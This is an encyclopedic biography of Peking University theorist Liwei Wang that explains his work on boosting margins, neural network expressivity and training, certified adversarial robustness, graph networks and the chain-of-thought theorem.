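# Liwei Wang, machine learning theorist at Peking University

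## Education, appointment and early learning theory, to 2016

Liwei Wang (王立威) is a professor at Peking University who works on the mathematical theory of machine learning, the study of programs that fit a rule to examples. Most of this theory concerns one of three questions: which functions a given type of model can represent (its expressive power), whether training finds a good one among them, and whether the trained model generalises, meaning it does well on data outside its training set. Wang has worked on all three, but until 2016 he worked mostly on generalisation.

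### Career and honours

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in 1999 and a master's in 2002, both in electronic engineering at Tsinghua University, and a doctorate in mathematics at Peking University in 2005, according to Peking University's *Wang, Liwei* (2019). The university's profiles give no dates for his posts, but his papers list his address as its Key Laboratory of Machine Perception by 2008 and show that he did part of his work on boosting while visiting Tokyo Institute of Technology. The 2019 profile lists him as a professor of computer science, while Peking University's *王立威* lists him in the School of Intelligence Science and Technology. He is also a part-time professor at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences.

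The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Liwei Wang 0001* to distinguish him from thirteen other researchers with the same name. In May 2025 his entry held 122 conference papers and 29 journal articles, which fits the university's figure of more than 150.

In 2010 the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems named Wang one of "AI's 10 to Watch", its biennial list of early-career researchers. Senior researchers nominate candidates, and a committee from the magazine's boards picks the ten (*AI's 10 to Watch*, 2011). Peking University describes him as the first Asian researcher on the list. In 2012 he won a grant for excellent young researchers from the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

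Wang is an associate editor of IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence, a leading journal. Peking University's web pages differ on his conference roles. His profile on its AI institute's site lists him as "program chair" of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, while his profile on its machine learning centre's site repeatedly lists him as "Area Chair". A few program chairs run the selection of papers for a whole conference, while each of many area chairs oversees the reviewing of one batch. Area chair is very probably right, because the centre's Chinese text uses the standard term for it (领域主席) and hardly anyone would be program chair repeatedly at all three conferences.

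### The boosting puzzle

Wang first became known for work on boosting, which combines many poor classifiers into an accurate one. The best-known boosting algorithm is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s. Each poor classifier, or base rule, outputs +1 or −1 and only has to do better than random guessing. A typical base rule is the decision stump, which compares a single feature of the input with a threshold.

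AdaBoost starts with equal weight on every training example. In each round it fits a base rule to the weighted examples and computes the rule's edge γ, the weight the rule gets right minus the weight it gets wrong. The rule then receives a vote of α = ½ ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) in the final classifier. The algorithm multiplies the weights of misclassified examples by e^α and the other weights by e^(−α), then rescales them all to sum to one. If a rule is right on 70% of the weight, its edge is 0.4 and its vote is about 0.42. After the update, the examples it got wrong hold half of the total weight, up from 30%. The same rule would now do no better than chance, so the next round has to find a different one.

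Every round makes the final classifier more complicated. One would expect it at some point to start fitting accidents of the training data and to do worse on new data, which is called overfitting. On many data sets this does not happen. The test error keeps falling after AdaBoost classifies every training example correctly, sometimes after thousands of rules. (The resistance is not complete: when many of the labels are wrong, boosting does overfit in the end.)

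In 1998 Schapire, Freund and two colleagues proposed an explanation based on margins. The margin is the gap between a model's score for the correct answer and its best score for a wrong one. In a two-way vote whose weights sum to one, it is the weight of the rules that are right minus the weight of those that are wrong. A classifier with no training errors may still have small margins on some examples, and further rounds of AdaBoost tend to increase them. Schapire and his colleagues proved a bound on the true error that does not include the number of rounds. For any threshold θ, with high probability, the true error is at most the fraction of training examples with margin θ or less, plus a term of order √(log n · log|H| / (nθ²)), where n is the number of examples and |H| the number of available base rules.

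The statistician Leo Breiman objected a year later. He proved a bound of order log n · log|H| / (nθ₀²), where θ₀ is the minimum margin, the smallest margin on any training example. This is roughly the square of the earlier term, so it is much smaller when both are well below one. If margins explain generalisation, an algorithm that maximises the minimum margin ought to beat AdaBoost. Breiman built such an algorithm, arc-gv, but it produced consistently higher test errors than AdaBoost despite its larger minimum margins. Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans ran a more controlled test with LP-AdaBoost, which keeps the rules that AdaBoost found and changes only their votes to make the minimum margin as large as possible. LP-AdaBoost also usually did worse than AdaBoost.

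In 2006, Lev Reyzin and Schapire answered part of this objection. Breiman had tried to hold the complexity of the base rules fixed by using decision trees with equal numbers of leaves, but they found that arc-gv grew much deeper trees than AdaBoost. When they repeated the comparison with stumps, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin and the higher error, but its margins as a whole now looked worse than AdaBoost's. This was suggestive but not conclusive, because Breiman's bound was still sharper and nobody had proved what makes one distribution of margins better than another.

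### The equilibrium margin

*On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms*, by Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues, supplied both missing pieces at the 2008 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). Peking University calls it the first COLT paper by authors from mainland China, although dblp lists a two-page item by Wang and Jufu Feng at the 2007 meeting. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues published the full account in 2011 as *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*.

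Their idea is to write off some of the training examples. For any fraction q, let θ(q) be the largest margin that all but a fraction q of the examples reach. A larger q counts against the classifier, but it buys a larger margin on the examples that remain. The bound takes the best trade available:

true error ≤ ln|H|/n + the minimum over q of D⁻¹(q, u(θ(q))),

where u(θ) = (1/n) · [(8/θ²) · ln(2n²/ln|H|) · ln(2|H|) + 2 ln|H| + ln(n/δ)]

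and δ is the permitted chance of failure. D⁻¹(q, u) is the highest true error rate that remains plausible after one has observed the rate q, with u as the allowance for chance. Formally, it is the p above q at which the relative entropy q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) equals u. The margin at the best q is the equilibrium margin, or Emargin, and that q is the Emargin error. Setting q to zero gives back the minimum margin, so Breiman's case is one option among many, and the new bound is sharper than his wherever his applies.

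Wang and colleagues begin as the 1998 proof did, by drawing N base rules at random in proportion to their votes and taking their unweighted average. If the margins are large, a small N is enough for the average to approximate the full vote, and there are at most |H|^N such averages however long the boosting ran. They then improve on the earlier proof by using a tighter inequality for the gap between observed and true error rates, which gives a gap of order u instead of √u when the observed rate is near zero.

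The difference shows in a small example with 100,000 training examples, 100 features each, and 20,000 possible stumps. Classifier A has margin 0.05 on 1,000 of the examples and 0.5 on the rest. Classifier B has margin 0.05 on the same 1,000 and only 0.1 on the rest. Neither makes a training error, and both have a minimum margin of 0.05. Breiman's formula therefore gives them the same value, which here is above one and so rules out no error rate. Writing off the worst 1% of examples, with δ at 0.05, gives A a u of about 0.07 and a bound on the true error of about 10%. For B, u is about 1.8 and the bound is about 85%. Even A's bound is loose, given that A classifies 99% of its training examples correctly by a wide margin.

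Wang and colleagues also proved that a classifier with a larger Emargin and a smaller Emargin error has a smaller bound. In the 2008 experiments, they ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 500 rounds on ten data sets, with stumps as base rules. The theory predicted a lower test error for AdaBoost on eight of them. AdaBoost did have the lower error on six of those eight, tied on one and lost on one, even though arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on nine of the ten data sets. The test errors differed by at most one percentage point.

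The more demanding 2011 tests compared AdaBoost with LP-AdaBoost on 17 data sets, with 50 runs on each, using first stumps and then trees with eight leaves. With stumps, the outcome agreed with the theory on 11 of the 12 larger data sets and four of the five small ones. With trees, it agreed on eight of the larger sets and only one of the small ones. In some of the remaining cases the theorem makes no prediction, because one classifier has both the larger Emargin and the larger Emargin error. The bound can also favour the classifier that does worse, as it did on a small breast cancer data set with trees. Wang and colleagues blame the looseness of the bound, which exceeds one half on most of the data sets, and the crude way it measures the complexity of trees. The Emargin is therefore useful for comparing classifiers but not for predicting their error rates.

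Zhi-Hua Zhou, a co-author of both papers, returned to the question with Wei Gao in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010), which proved a bound in terms of the kth smallest margin. The bound resembles Breiman's when k is one and the Emargin bound when k is chosen optimally. Using only the quantities in the 1998 theorem, Gao and Zhou then derived a bound sharper than Breiman's, so one could defend the original explanation against Breiman without a new kind of margin. Another bound uses the average margin and the spread of the margins. The average alone is not enough, as they show with three classifiers that have the same average margin but error rates of one half, one third and zero. It is hard to say whether their main bound or the Emargin bound is tighter, since D⁻¹ has no closed form.

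Work on the problem has continued. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) still treats the kth-margin bound as the benchmark to improve on. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives the first asymptotically tight bound of this type, and *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) proves an upper bound on AdaBoost's error that matches the known lower bound up to constant factors. All three papers base their arguments on margins. Breiman's objection has not held up, and the Emargin bound is no longer the best available.

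### Images, labels, privacy and ranking

Wang's early papers range well beyond boosting. In 2005 he, Yan Zhang and Jufu Feng published the image Euclidean distance. The ordinary distance between two images compares them pixel by pixel, so a bright dot that moves by one pixel counts as much as one that moves across the whole picture. The new distance also includes the product of the differences at each pair of pixels, weighted by exp(−r²/2) for pixels r apart. This makes the squared distance for a one-pixel move 39% of that for a long one. The new distance equals the ordinary distance between the two images after a fixed blurring, so existing recognition methods can use it without redesign.

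In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person should label, which can reduce the number of labels needed. For example, if an unknown cut-off separates negative from positive examples among a thousand points on a line, repeated halving finds it with about ten labels. Noise and irregular boundaries can eliminate this saving. Wang proved that, given a condition on the noise, the saving is polynomial when the boundary and the data distribution are smooth to a finite order, and exponential when they are infinitely smooth. Peking University lists the exponential case among his main results.

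Smoothness also helps in answering database queries privately. An algorithm is differentially private, with parameter ε, if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Ziteng Wang, Kai Fan, Jiaqi Zhang and Liwei Wang (NIPS 2013) considered queries that average a smooth function over a database. Such a function is close to a combination of a few simple waves, so the database's owner can publish noisy averages of the waves once, and users can calculate their answers from these averages. For n records with d attributes and functions with bounded derivatives up to order K, the error is of order n^(−K/(2d+K))/ε. When K exceeds 2d, the error shrinks faster with n than the ordinary sampling error of 1/√n. A longer paper followed in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2016.

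Liwei Wang co-wrote a 2013 COLT paper with Yining Wang, the first author, Di He and others on NDCG, a standard score for search engines and other ranking systems. NDCG adds up the relevance of the listed items, discounting each by the logarithm of its position, and divides by the total for the ideal order. They proved that as the list grows, the score tends to 1 for every ranking function, good or bad, because the logarithm grows so slowly. In a list of a million items, the discounts at the middle and at the end differ by only about 5%, so the order of most of the list hardly affects the score. They also proved that for two substantially different ranking functions, NDCG almost always puts the same one ahead once the list is long enough, even as both scores approach 1.

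## Training deep networks and certifying their robustness, 2017 to 2022

From 2017 Wang worked mainly on deep neural networks. A network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. An ordinary neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function called the activation to the sum. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of neurons in its widest layer.

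### Width, gradient descent and normalisation

By a classical theorem, a two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it is wide enough. Lu, Pu and colleagues (2017), in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, asked how narrow a network can be if its depth is unlimited. They proved that for n inputs, ReLU networks of width n + 4 can approximate any function whose absolute value has a finite integral, with error measured as the total area between the function and its approximation. Their construction divides space into small cubes and handles them one at a time. In each layer, n neurons pass the input along unchanged, two store the running total, and two work on the current cube.

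A network of width n is not enough, because from almost every point there is a direction in which its output never changes, and over the whole space it does no better than a constant zero. Sejun Park and colleagues later showed that the exact threshold is n + 1. Lu and colleagues left open whether a narrow network can always replace a wide one without becoming enormously larger. Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved in 2022 that it can, so depth matters more than width for expressive power.

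Even if a network can represent a function, training may not find it. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution, yet large networks usually reach zero training error. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Simon Du, Wang and colleagues, proved that gradient descent brings sufficiently wide networks to zero training error when the activation function is smooth, training minimises squared error, and no two training inputs are multiples of each other.

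The proof tracks the vector of errors on the n training examples. Each training step multiplies this vector by roughly I − ηG, where η is the step size and G is an n × n matrix that measures how similarly each pair of examples changes the weights. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of G stays above some positive number, the total error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. In a very wide network, each weight hardly moves during training, so G stays close to its initial value, whose smallest eigenvalue is above such a number.

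The proof by Du and colleagues requires a width that grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, which for 50,000 images is about 6 × 10¹⁸ before any other factors. For plain networks, the required width also grows exponentially with depth. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that such theories required networks several orders of magnitude larger than those in use. They proved convergence for networks whose parameter count grows only linearly with the number of examples. The result by Du and colleagues also concerns only training error, and it holds even for random labels, from which no network can generalise.

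Wang's next result on training was about the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer layer contains two sub-layers, and a direct path adds each sub-layer's input to its output. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a list of values to have mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned scale and offset. The original transformer of 2017 normalises after each addition, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. The alternative is to normalise only the values entering the sub-layer, not those on the direct path.

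In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong, Yang and colleagues, including Wang, compared normalising after each sublayer, as in the original transformer, with normalising before it. They proved that in the original order, gradients near the output are large at the start of training, however deep the network. With normalisation first, these gradients shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of layers. Large gradients make large training steps unstable, which explains why practitioners had to start with tiny steps and increase them gradually, a procedure called warm-up. With normalisation first, the researchers dropped warm-up and got comparable results in less training time. Their theory covers only the start of training. Both orders were in wide use by 2023, according to *Introduction to Transformers* (2023).

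### Attacks and proofs

Most of Wang's work on deep networks in these years dealt with adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The altered image can look identical to the original. Researchers usually limit how much any single value in the image can change, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit is 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are almost purely black and white. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limit is 8/255, so each colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

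The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, paired with the correct answers. To test the trained network, researchers attack it again and count how many of its answers stay correct. This gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack may succeed where the tested one failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues used better attacks to break most of the defences they examined.

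Certified robustness is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter a model's answer on a given input. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test examples that it classifies correctly and that have such a proof. Its accuracy under any attack of that size is at least this high. Finding the exact size at which an answer first changes is NP-hard for ordinary ReLU networks and, in practice, infeasible for large ones. Certification methods therefore compute a smaller radius within which the answer is guaranteed not to change.

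One such method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the network's most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for any change to the image within a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the top two answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

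*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to enlarge this radius without using any attacks. Counting votes gives no usable gradient, so the method replaced the counts with the average probability that the network assigns to each answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its average certified radius was 0.544, compared with 0.528 for the best adversarially trained model, and training took 118 hours instead of 193. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, MACER certified more images than the adversarially trained model at radii up to 0.5 but fewer at 0.75.

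Smoothing works poorly against the usual pixel-wise attack. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, and Zhai and colleagues certified only 22% of test images at a radius of 1.75. The guarantee is also probabilistic, and computing it can take 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

### Distance networks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, changed the neuron instead. The first author was Wang's student Bohang Zhang. In their distance network, a neuron with inputs x₁, …, x_d, weights w₁, …, w_d and bias b outputs

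u(x) = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

If the inputs are (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), the weights (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) and the bias zero, the absolute differences between inputs and weights are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, and the output is the largest, 0.6. If an attacker may move every input by up to 0.05, each difference changes by at most 0.05, and so does the largest, so the output stays between 0.55 and 0.65. In an ordinary neuron with weights 2, −3 and 1, the same attacker can move the weighted sum by up to 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.3.

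If no input to the network changes by more than ε, no output of the first layer does either. These outputs are the inputs of the second layer, so the same bound holds for every layer. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most as much as its input when both changes are measured by their largest coordinate.

The network gives each class a score, the negative of the corresponding final output, and chooses the class with the highest. The certificate depends on the margin between the top two scores. An attack of size ε can lower the top score by at most ε and raise the runner-up by at most ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2ε, and the answer cannot change while ε is less than half the margin. If the top two scores are −0.20 and −0.31, the margin is 0.11 and the answer is safe against any change below 0.055, or about 14/255. With a margin of 0.05, the safe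 radius is 0.025, so the image counts as a failure at 8/255 (about 0.031) even if no attack of that size can change the answer. Checking an image takes one ordinary run of the network.

Zhang and colleagues proved that even with this restriction, distance networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, with a width only two more than the number of inputs. They adapted the construction from the 2017 width theorem, which added up many cubes. Because that sum would break the Lipschitz property, they took the maximum of many pyramids, each with sides of slope one.

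In their experiments, a pure distance network had a certified accuracy of 92.64% on MNIST for perturbations of up to 0.3, and 33.30% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. The higher figures in the paper's abstract, 93.09% and 35.42%, come from a hybrid with a small conventional network on top, which needs a more complicated certificate. The best earlier result on CIFAR-10 was 33.38%. Attacks reduced the pure network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 37.46%, so the certificate understated its robustness by at most about four percentage points. The network classified only 56.80% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while conventional networks exceed 90%.

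Distance networks were also hard to train because only the largest difference affects a neuron's output. The gradient is zero for all the neuron's other weights, so direct training updated less than 1% of the parameters in a pass through the data. The researchers therefore replaced the maximum with the smoother expression (Σ|xᵢ − wᵢ|^p)^(1/p). They began with p = 8, raised it gradually to 1,000, and finished with the true maximum.

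Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) identified a side effect of this remedy in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*. The smoothed neuron is not 1-Lipschitz. With p = 8, the six layers of the CIFAR-10 network can amplify small changes by a factor of up to about 568, so a margin that looks large early in training guarantees almost nothing. The hinge loss used in training rewarded margins only up to a fixed target. As p rose, the margins collapsed, and by then the gradients were too sparse to restore them. At the end of training, only 1.62% of the training images reached the target.

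The new scheme initially relies mainly on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as margins grow and sets no target margin. As p rises, the scheme shifts to a version of the hinge loss that excludes misclassified images. With the same architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.30% to 40.06% at 8/255 and from 19.28% to 29.04% at 16/255. On MNIST, which left little room for improvement, it rose from 92.64% to 93.20%.

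Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer distance network can classify every training example with a certified radius of r if examples of different classes are always more than 2r apart, so the architecture had not been the obstacle. The network has one hidden neuron per training example, with the example itself as the weights, and its outputs can measure the distance to the nearest example of each class. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

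### Why ordinary Lipschitz networks fall short

An ordinary network can also be made 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of each neuron's weights sum to at most one and the activation never increases the difference between two inputs. Such networks had given very poor certificates for pixel-wise attacks. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) traced the failure to simple logical functions such as OR, which is 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1.

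For a network with d input coordinates, the all-zero vector and the d vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere all differ from one another by a full unit in some coordinate, so a suitable 1-Lipschitz classifier can give each of them a certified radius of 1/2. In an ordinary first-layer neuron, changing coordinate i from 0 to 1 while the others stay at zero moves the output by at most |wᵢ|. These absolute weights sum to at most one, so the d changes, each made separately from the all-zero vector, move the output by at most one in total. The same limit holds for neurons in every later layer, because each also takes a weighted sum with total absolute weight at most one.

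The classifier has two output scores, so the d switches move them by at most 2 in total, and at least one switch moves them by no more than 2/d. That switch must change a margin of m for "0" into a margin of m for "1", which takes a movement of 2m. Hence m is at most 1/d and the certified radius is at most 1/(2d), whatever the activation, depth or width. For 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the bound on the radius is about 0.0006. A single distance neuron, however, can compute OR exactly. If all its weights and its bias equal −c, for a large enough c, its output is the largest input.

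Zhang and colleagues proved the limit for every non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, including AND and majority. The limit applies to networks that restrict each layer separately, and a more elaborate calculation of the Lipschitz bound might avoid it. It does not apply to Euclidean distance, for which ordinary Lipschitz networks do much better.

An earlier design, GroupSort, avoids the problem in principle by sorting the values within a layer. The version used in practice sorts them only in pairs, so some logical functions need a depth proportional to the number of inputs. The GroupSort networks that people could train were shallow, and their certified accuracy on MNIST was 2% for perturbations of up to 0.3.

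SortNet, introduced in the 2022 paper, combines both ideas. Each neuron shifts its inputs by its own offsets, applies an activation, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum. It becomes a distance neuron if the activation is the absolute value and all the weight is on the largest result. Sorting is slow, so the researchers used weights proportional to 1, ρ, ρ² and so on, with ρ below one. During training they could then avoid sorting by dropping each value at random with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest. On average, this equals the weighted sum.

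SortNet's certified accuracy was 93.40% on MNIST for perturbations of up to 0.3 and 40.39% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, only slightly higher than the improved distance network's. The gain was larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 54.12% to 56.94%, although a rival method that took about a day to certify the test set had reached 60.5%. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, SortNet reached 9.54% at 1/255, compared with 8.73% for the best earlier method, and each training pass took about a seventh as long.

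### Robustness on new data

Adversarial training can raise accuracy under attack to nearly 100% on the CIFAR-10 training images, but accuracy under attack is far lower on test images. For distance networks, Zhang and colleagues gave a bound that resembles the margin bounds for boosting. In the two-class case, the error under attacks of size r is at most the share of training examples with margin δ + r or less, plus a term of order LW²/(δ√n) for depth L, width W and n examples. For their CIFAR-10 network, this term is about 700,000 even at δ = 1, so the bound places no useful limit on the error.

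Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, argued that networks may fail to generalize robustly because they are too small. They proved that a ReLU network with roughly N × d parameters can correctly classify N well-separated training examples, each with d features, under adversarial attack. Classifying new data robustly can require a network whose size is exponential in d, even when a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly.

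Their proof takes a grid of points on a plane and moves each point a tiny distance off it, to a side chosen at random. That side determines the point's class, so the plane still classifies every point correctly. But an attacker can push each point just across the plane, so a robust classifier must give the right label to the whole neighbourhood of every grid point. In effect, it has to store an independent random label for each one. With ten coordinates and ten grid positions per coordinate, the plane has nine dimensions and a billion grid points. A network with few parameters can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings.

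The full theorem also covers networks that make some errors. For d inputs, there are two classes at least 2ε apart on which any ReLU network with fewer than about (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) parameters has a robust test error above a fixed constant, provided that the data cover every region. For ε = 0.05 and d = 784, the threshold is on the order of 10¹³⁰ parameters. The bound also applies to distance networks, because a somewhat larger ReLU network can compute the same function as a distance network.

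This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble such a grid. Images probably lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, perhaps about ten for MNIST. Li and colleagues proved that if the data lie on a well-behaved surface of k dimensions, a network size roughly exponential in k is enough, and in the worst case necessary. They proved that this size is enough only when the altered images also stay on the surface, but a real attacker can change pixels freely. They conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than poor training algorithms, causes low robust test accuracy. The gain of nearly seven points from better training of the same distance network suggests that algorithms were part of the problem, at least for that design.

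### Later results and what a certificate leaves out

In 2024 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues overtook SortNet on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reaching about 63% with conventional networks and a mixture of adversarial and certified training. At 8/255 they reached about 35%, below SortNet's 40%. Even 40% leaves most test images without a certificate at a change too small for most people to notice.

A certificate of this kind covers only small changes to each pixel value. Moving a bright dot by one pixel changes two pixels by almost the full range, about thirty times the limit of 8/255, even though the change is smaller than for a long move under Wang's image Euclidean distance. Rotation, a change of lighting or a sticker on a road sign can also exceed the limit while leaving the object recognisable. Certified accuracy is also measured on test images from the same collection as the training images,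 and it may be much lower for pictures from a different camera or setting.

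## What graph networks and transformers can compute, from 2023

From 2023, Wang's group studied which functions graph neural networks and transformers can represent, a question it had already asked about ReLU and distance networks. A graph neural network takes as input a set of points and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

### Graph networks and the colouring test

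An ordinary graph network keeps a list of numbers for each point and repeatedly updates it from the lists of the point's neighbours. In 2019 two groups of researchers proved that such a network can never tell two graphs apart if the Weisfeiler-Lehman test cannot. This test, from 1968, starts by giving every point the same colour. In each round, two points of the same colour continue to match only if their neighbours have the same colours in the same numbers. Once the colours stop splitting, the test counts the points of each colour. If the counts differ, the graphs are different, but different graphs can also have equal counts.

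The test cannot distinguish a hexagon with one long diagonal from two triangles joined by a single link. Both graphs have six points and seven links. After one round, each has two points of one colour, with three links each, and four points of another, with two links each. In both graphs, every three-link point has one three-link neighbour and two two-link neighbours, and every two-link point has one neighbour of each kind, so the colours never split again. Removing the link between the triangles, or the point at either end of it, disconnects the second graph, but the hexagon stays connected after the loss of any one link or point. An ordinary graph network therefore cannot detect such cut edges and cut points.

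Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity*, found that only one existing family of graph networks could. Their own method lets each point take account of every other point and how far away it is. In the hexagon, a point with two links is at distances 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 from the others. In the joined triangles, the distances are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the method can tell the two graphs apart.

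Shortest-path distances are enough to find every cut edge but not every cut point. For cut points the method uses resistance distance, the electrical resistance between two points when each link is treated as a one-ohm resistor. If every route from u to w passes through v, the resistance from u to w equals the sum of the resistances from u to v and from v to w. If some route avoids v, the resistance from u to w is less than that sum. In the joined triangles, the resistance from an outer corner to the near end of the joining link is 2/3 and the link adds 1, so the resistance to the far end is 5/3. In the hexagon, the corresponding two parts are 0.73 and 0.60, which sum to 1.33, but the resistance to the far end is 0.93.

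The paper was one of four to win an ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award. A committee chose the winners from an initial pool of 67, according to programme chair Mengdi Wang (2023) in *Announcing the ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients*.

In *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (2024), Zhang, Gai and colleagues later described each design by the patterns it can count. A count is the number of ways to map a pattern into the graph so that linked nodes stay linked. Ordinary graph networks can count all patterns without loops and no others, so they cannot detect that the joined triangles contain two triangles and the hexagon contains none.

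### The chain-of-thought theorem

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes one token at a time. For each new token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small neural network then processes each position separately. A model that has to answer immediately therefore uses the same number of layers for a long calculation as for a short one.

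By 2022 researchers had found that language models did much better at mathematics if they wrote out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical reason for this in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, which they presented in a talk at the NeurIPS conference. Guhao Feng proposed the approach and proved the impossibility results, Feng and Bohang Zhang proved the positive results, and Di He and Wang led the research.

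Their main example is arithmetic with brackets and the four basic operations, modulo a prime number p. Only the remainder after division by p counts, so there are just p different numbers and each can have its own token. The impossibility theorem assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Under that assumption, for any prime p, any number of layers L and any polynomial Q, there is a length n at which no transformer with L layers and a width of at most Q(n) can directly give the right answer to every expression of up to n tokens. Width means the number of values the network holds for each token, and each value may have a number of bits proportional to log n.

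The two classes describe what circuits of logic gates can compute when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. A TC⁰ circuit has a fixed depth, but each gate may take any number of inputs and may output their majority value. In an NC¹ circuit, each gate takes only a few inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already shown that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything the theorem's transformers can compute in one pass. Feng and colleagues proved that evaluating expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. If one of these transformers could evaluate expressions in one pass, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal.

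Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ. In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* still described the question as a fundamental open problem, and no proof seems to have appeared since. If the classes were equal, the impossibility theorem would not rule anything out.

The positive theorem needs no such assumption. For every n, there is a transformer with five layers and five attention heads (separate attention mechanisms) per layer that writes a correct step-by-step solution to every expression of up to n tokens. Its width does not depend on n, but its weights may have to change as n grows. The weights grow at most polynomially with n, so the same limited precision is enough.

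### Why the steps help

In the solutions that the theorem covers, each step carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. It always takes the leftmost operation that is ready, meaning that both of its inputs are plain numbers and no other operation has to come before it. For 2 × (3 + 4) + 5 modulo 11, the model writes

2 × (3 + 4) + 5 = 2 × 7 + 5 = 3 + 5 = 8.

Only 3 + 4 can be computed at first. Replacing (3 + 4) with 7 gives 2 × 7 + 5, where the multiplication sign before the 7 means the multiplication must come before the addition. The product is 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. Adding 5 gives 8, which is also the remainder of the ordinary answer, 19.

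Whether an operation can be computed yet depends only on its two numbers, its sign and one token on either side. Attention heads fetch these five tokens, and the rest of the layer looks up the result in a table of fixed size. This takes the same amount of work however many operations the expression has. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a result from the last layer goes back into the first. A calculation can therefore pass through more layers as the model writes more tokens, and the limit on fixed-depth circuits no longer applies.

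The drawback is that solutions get long, because every step copies what remains of the expression. An expression with k operations and no brackets takes about k² tokens to solve, or about 10,000 tokens for 100 operations.

The paper proves the same pair of results for systems of linear equations modulo p, where four layers are enough. The written steps are those of Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time from all the equations but one. For example, take

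2x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ = 8, x₁ + 7x₂ = 0 and 2x₂ + x₃ = 1, modulo 11.

Modulo 11, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, so the first equation becomes x₁ + 7x₂ + 7x₃ = 4. Subtracting this from the second leaves 4x₃ = 7, and two more steps give x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 10.

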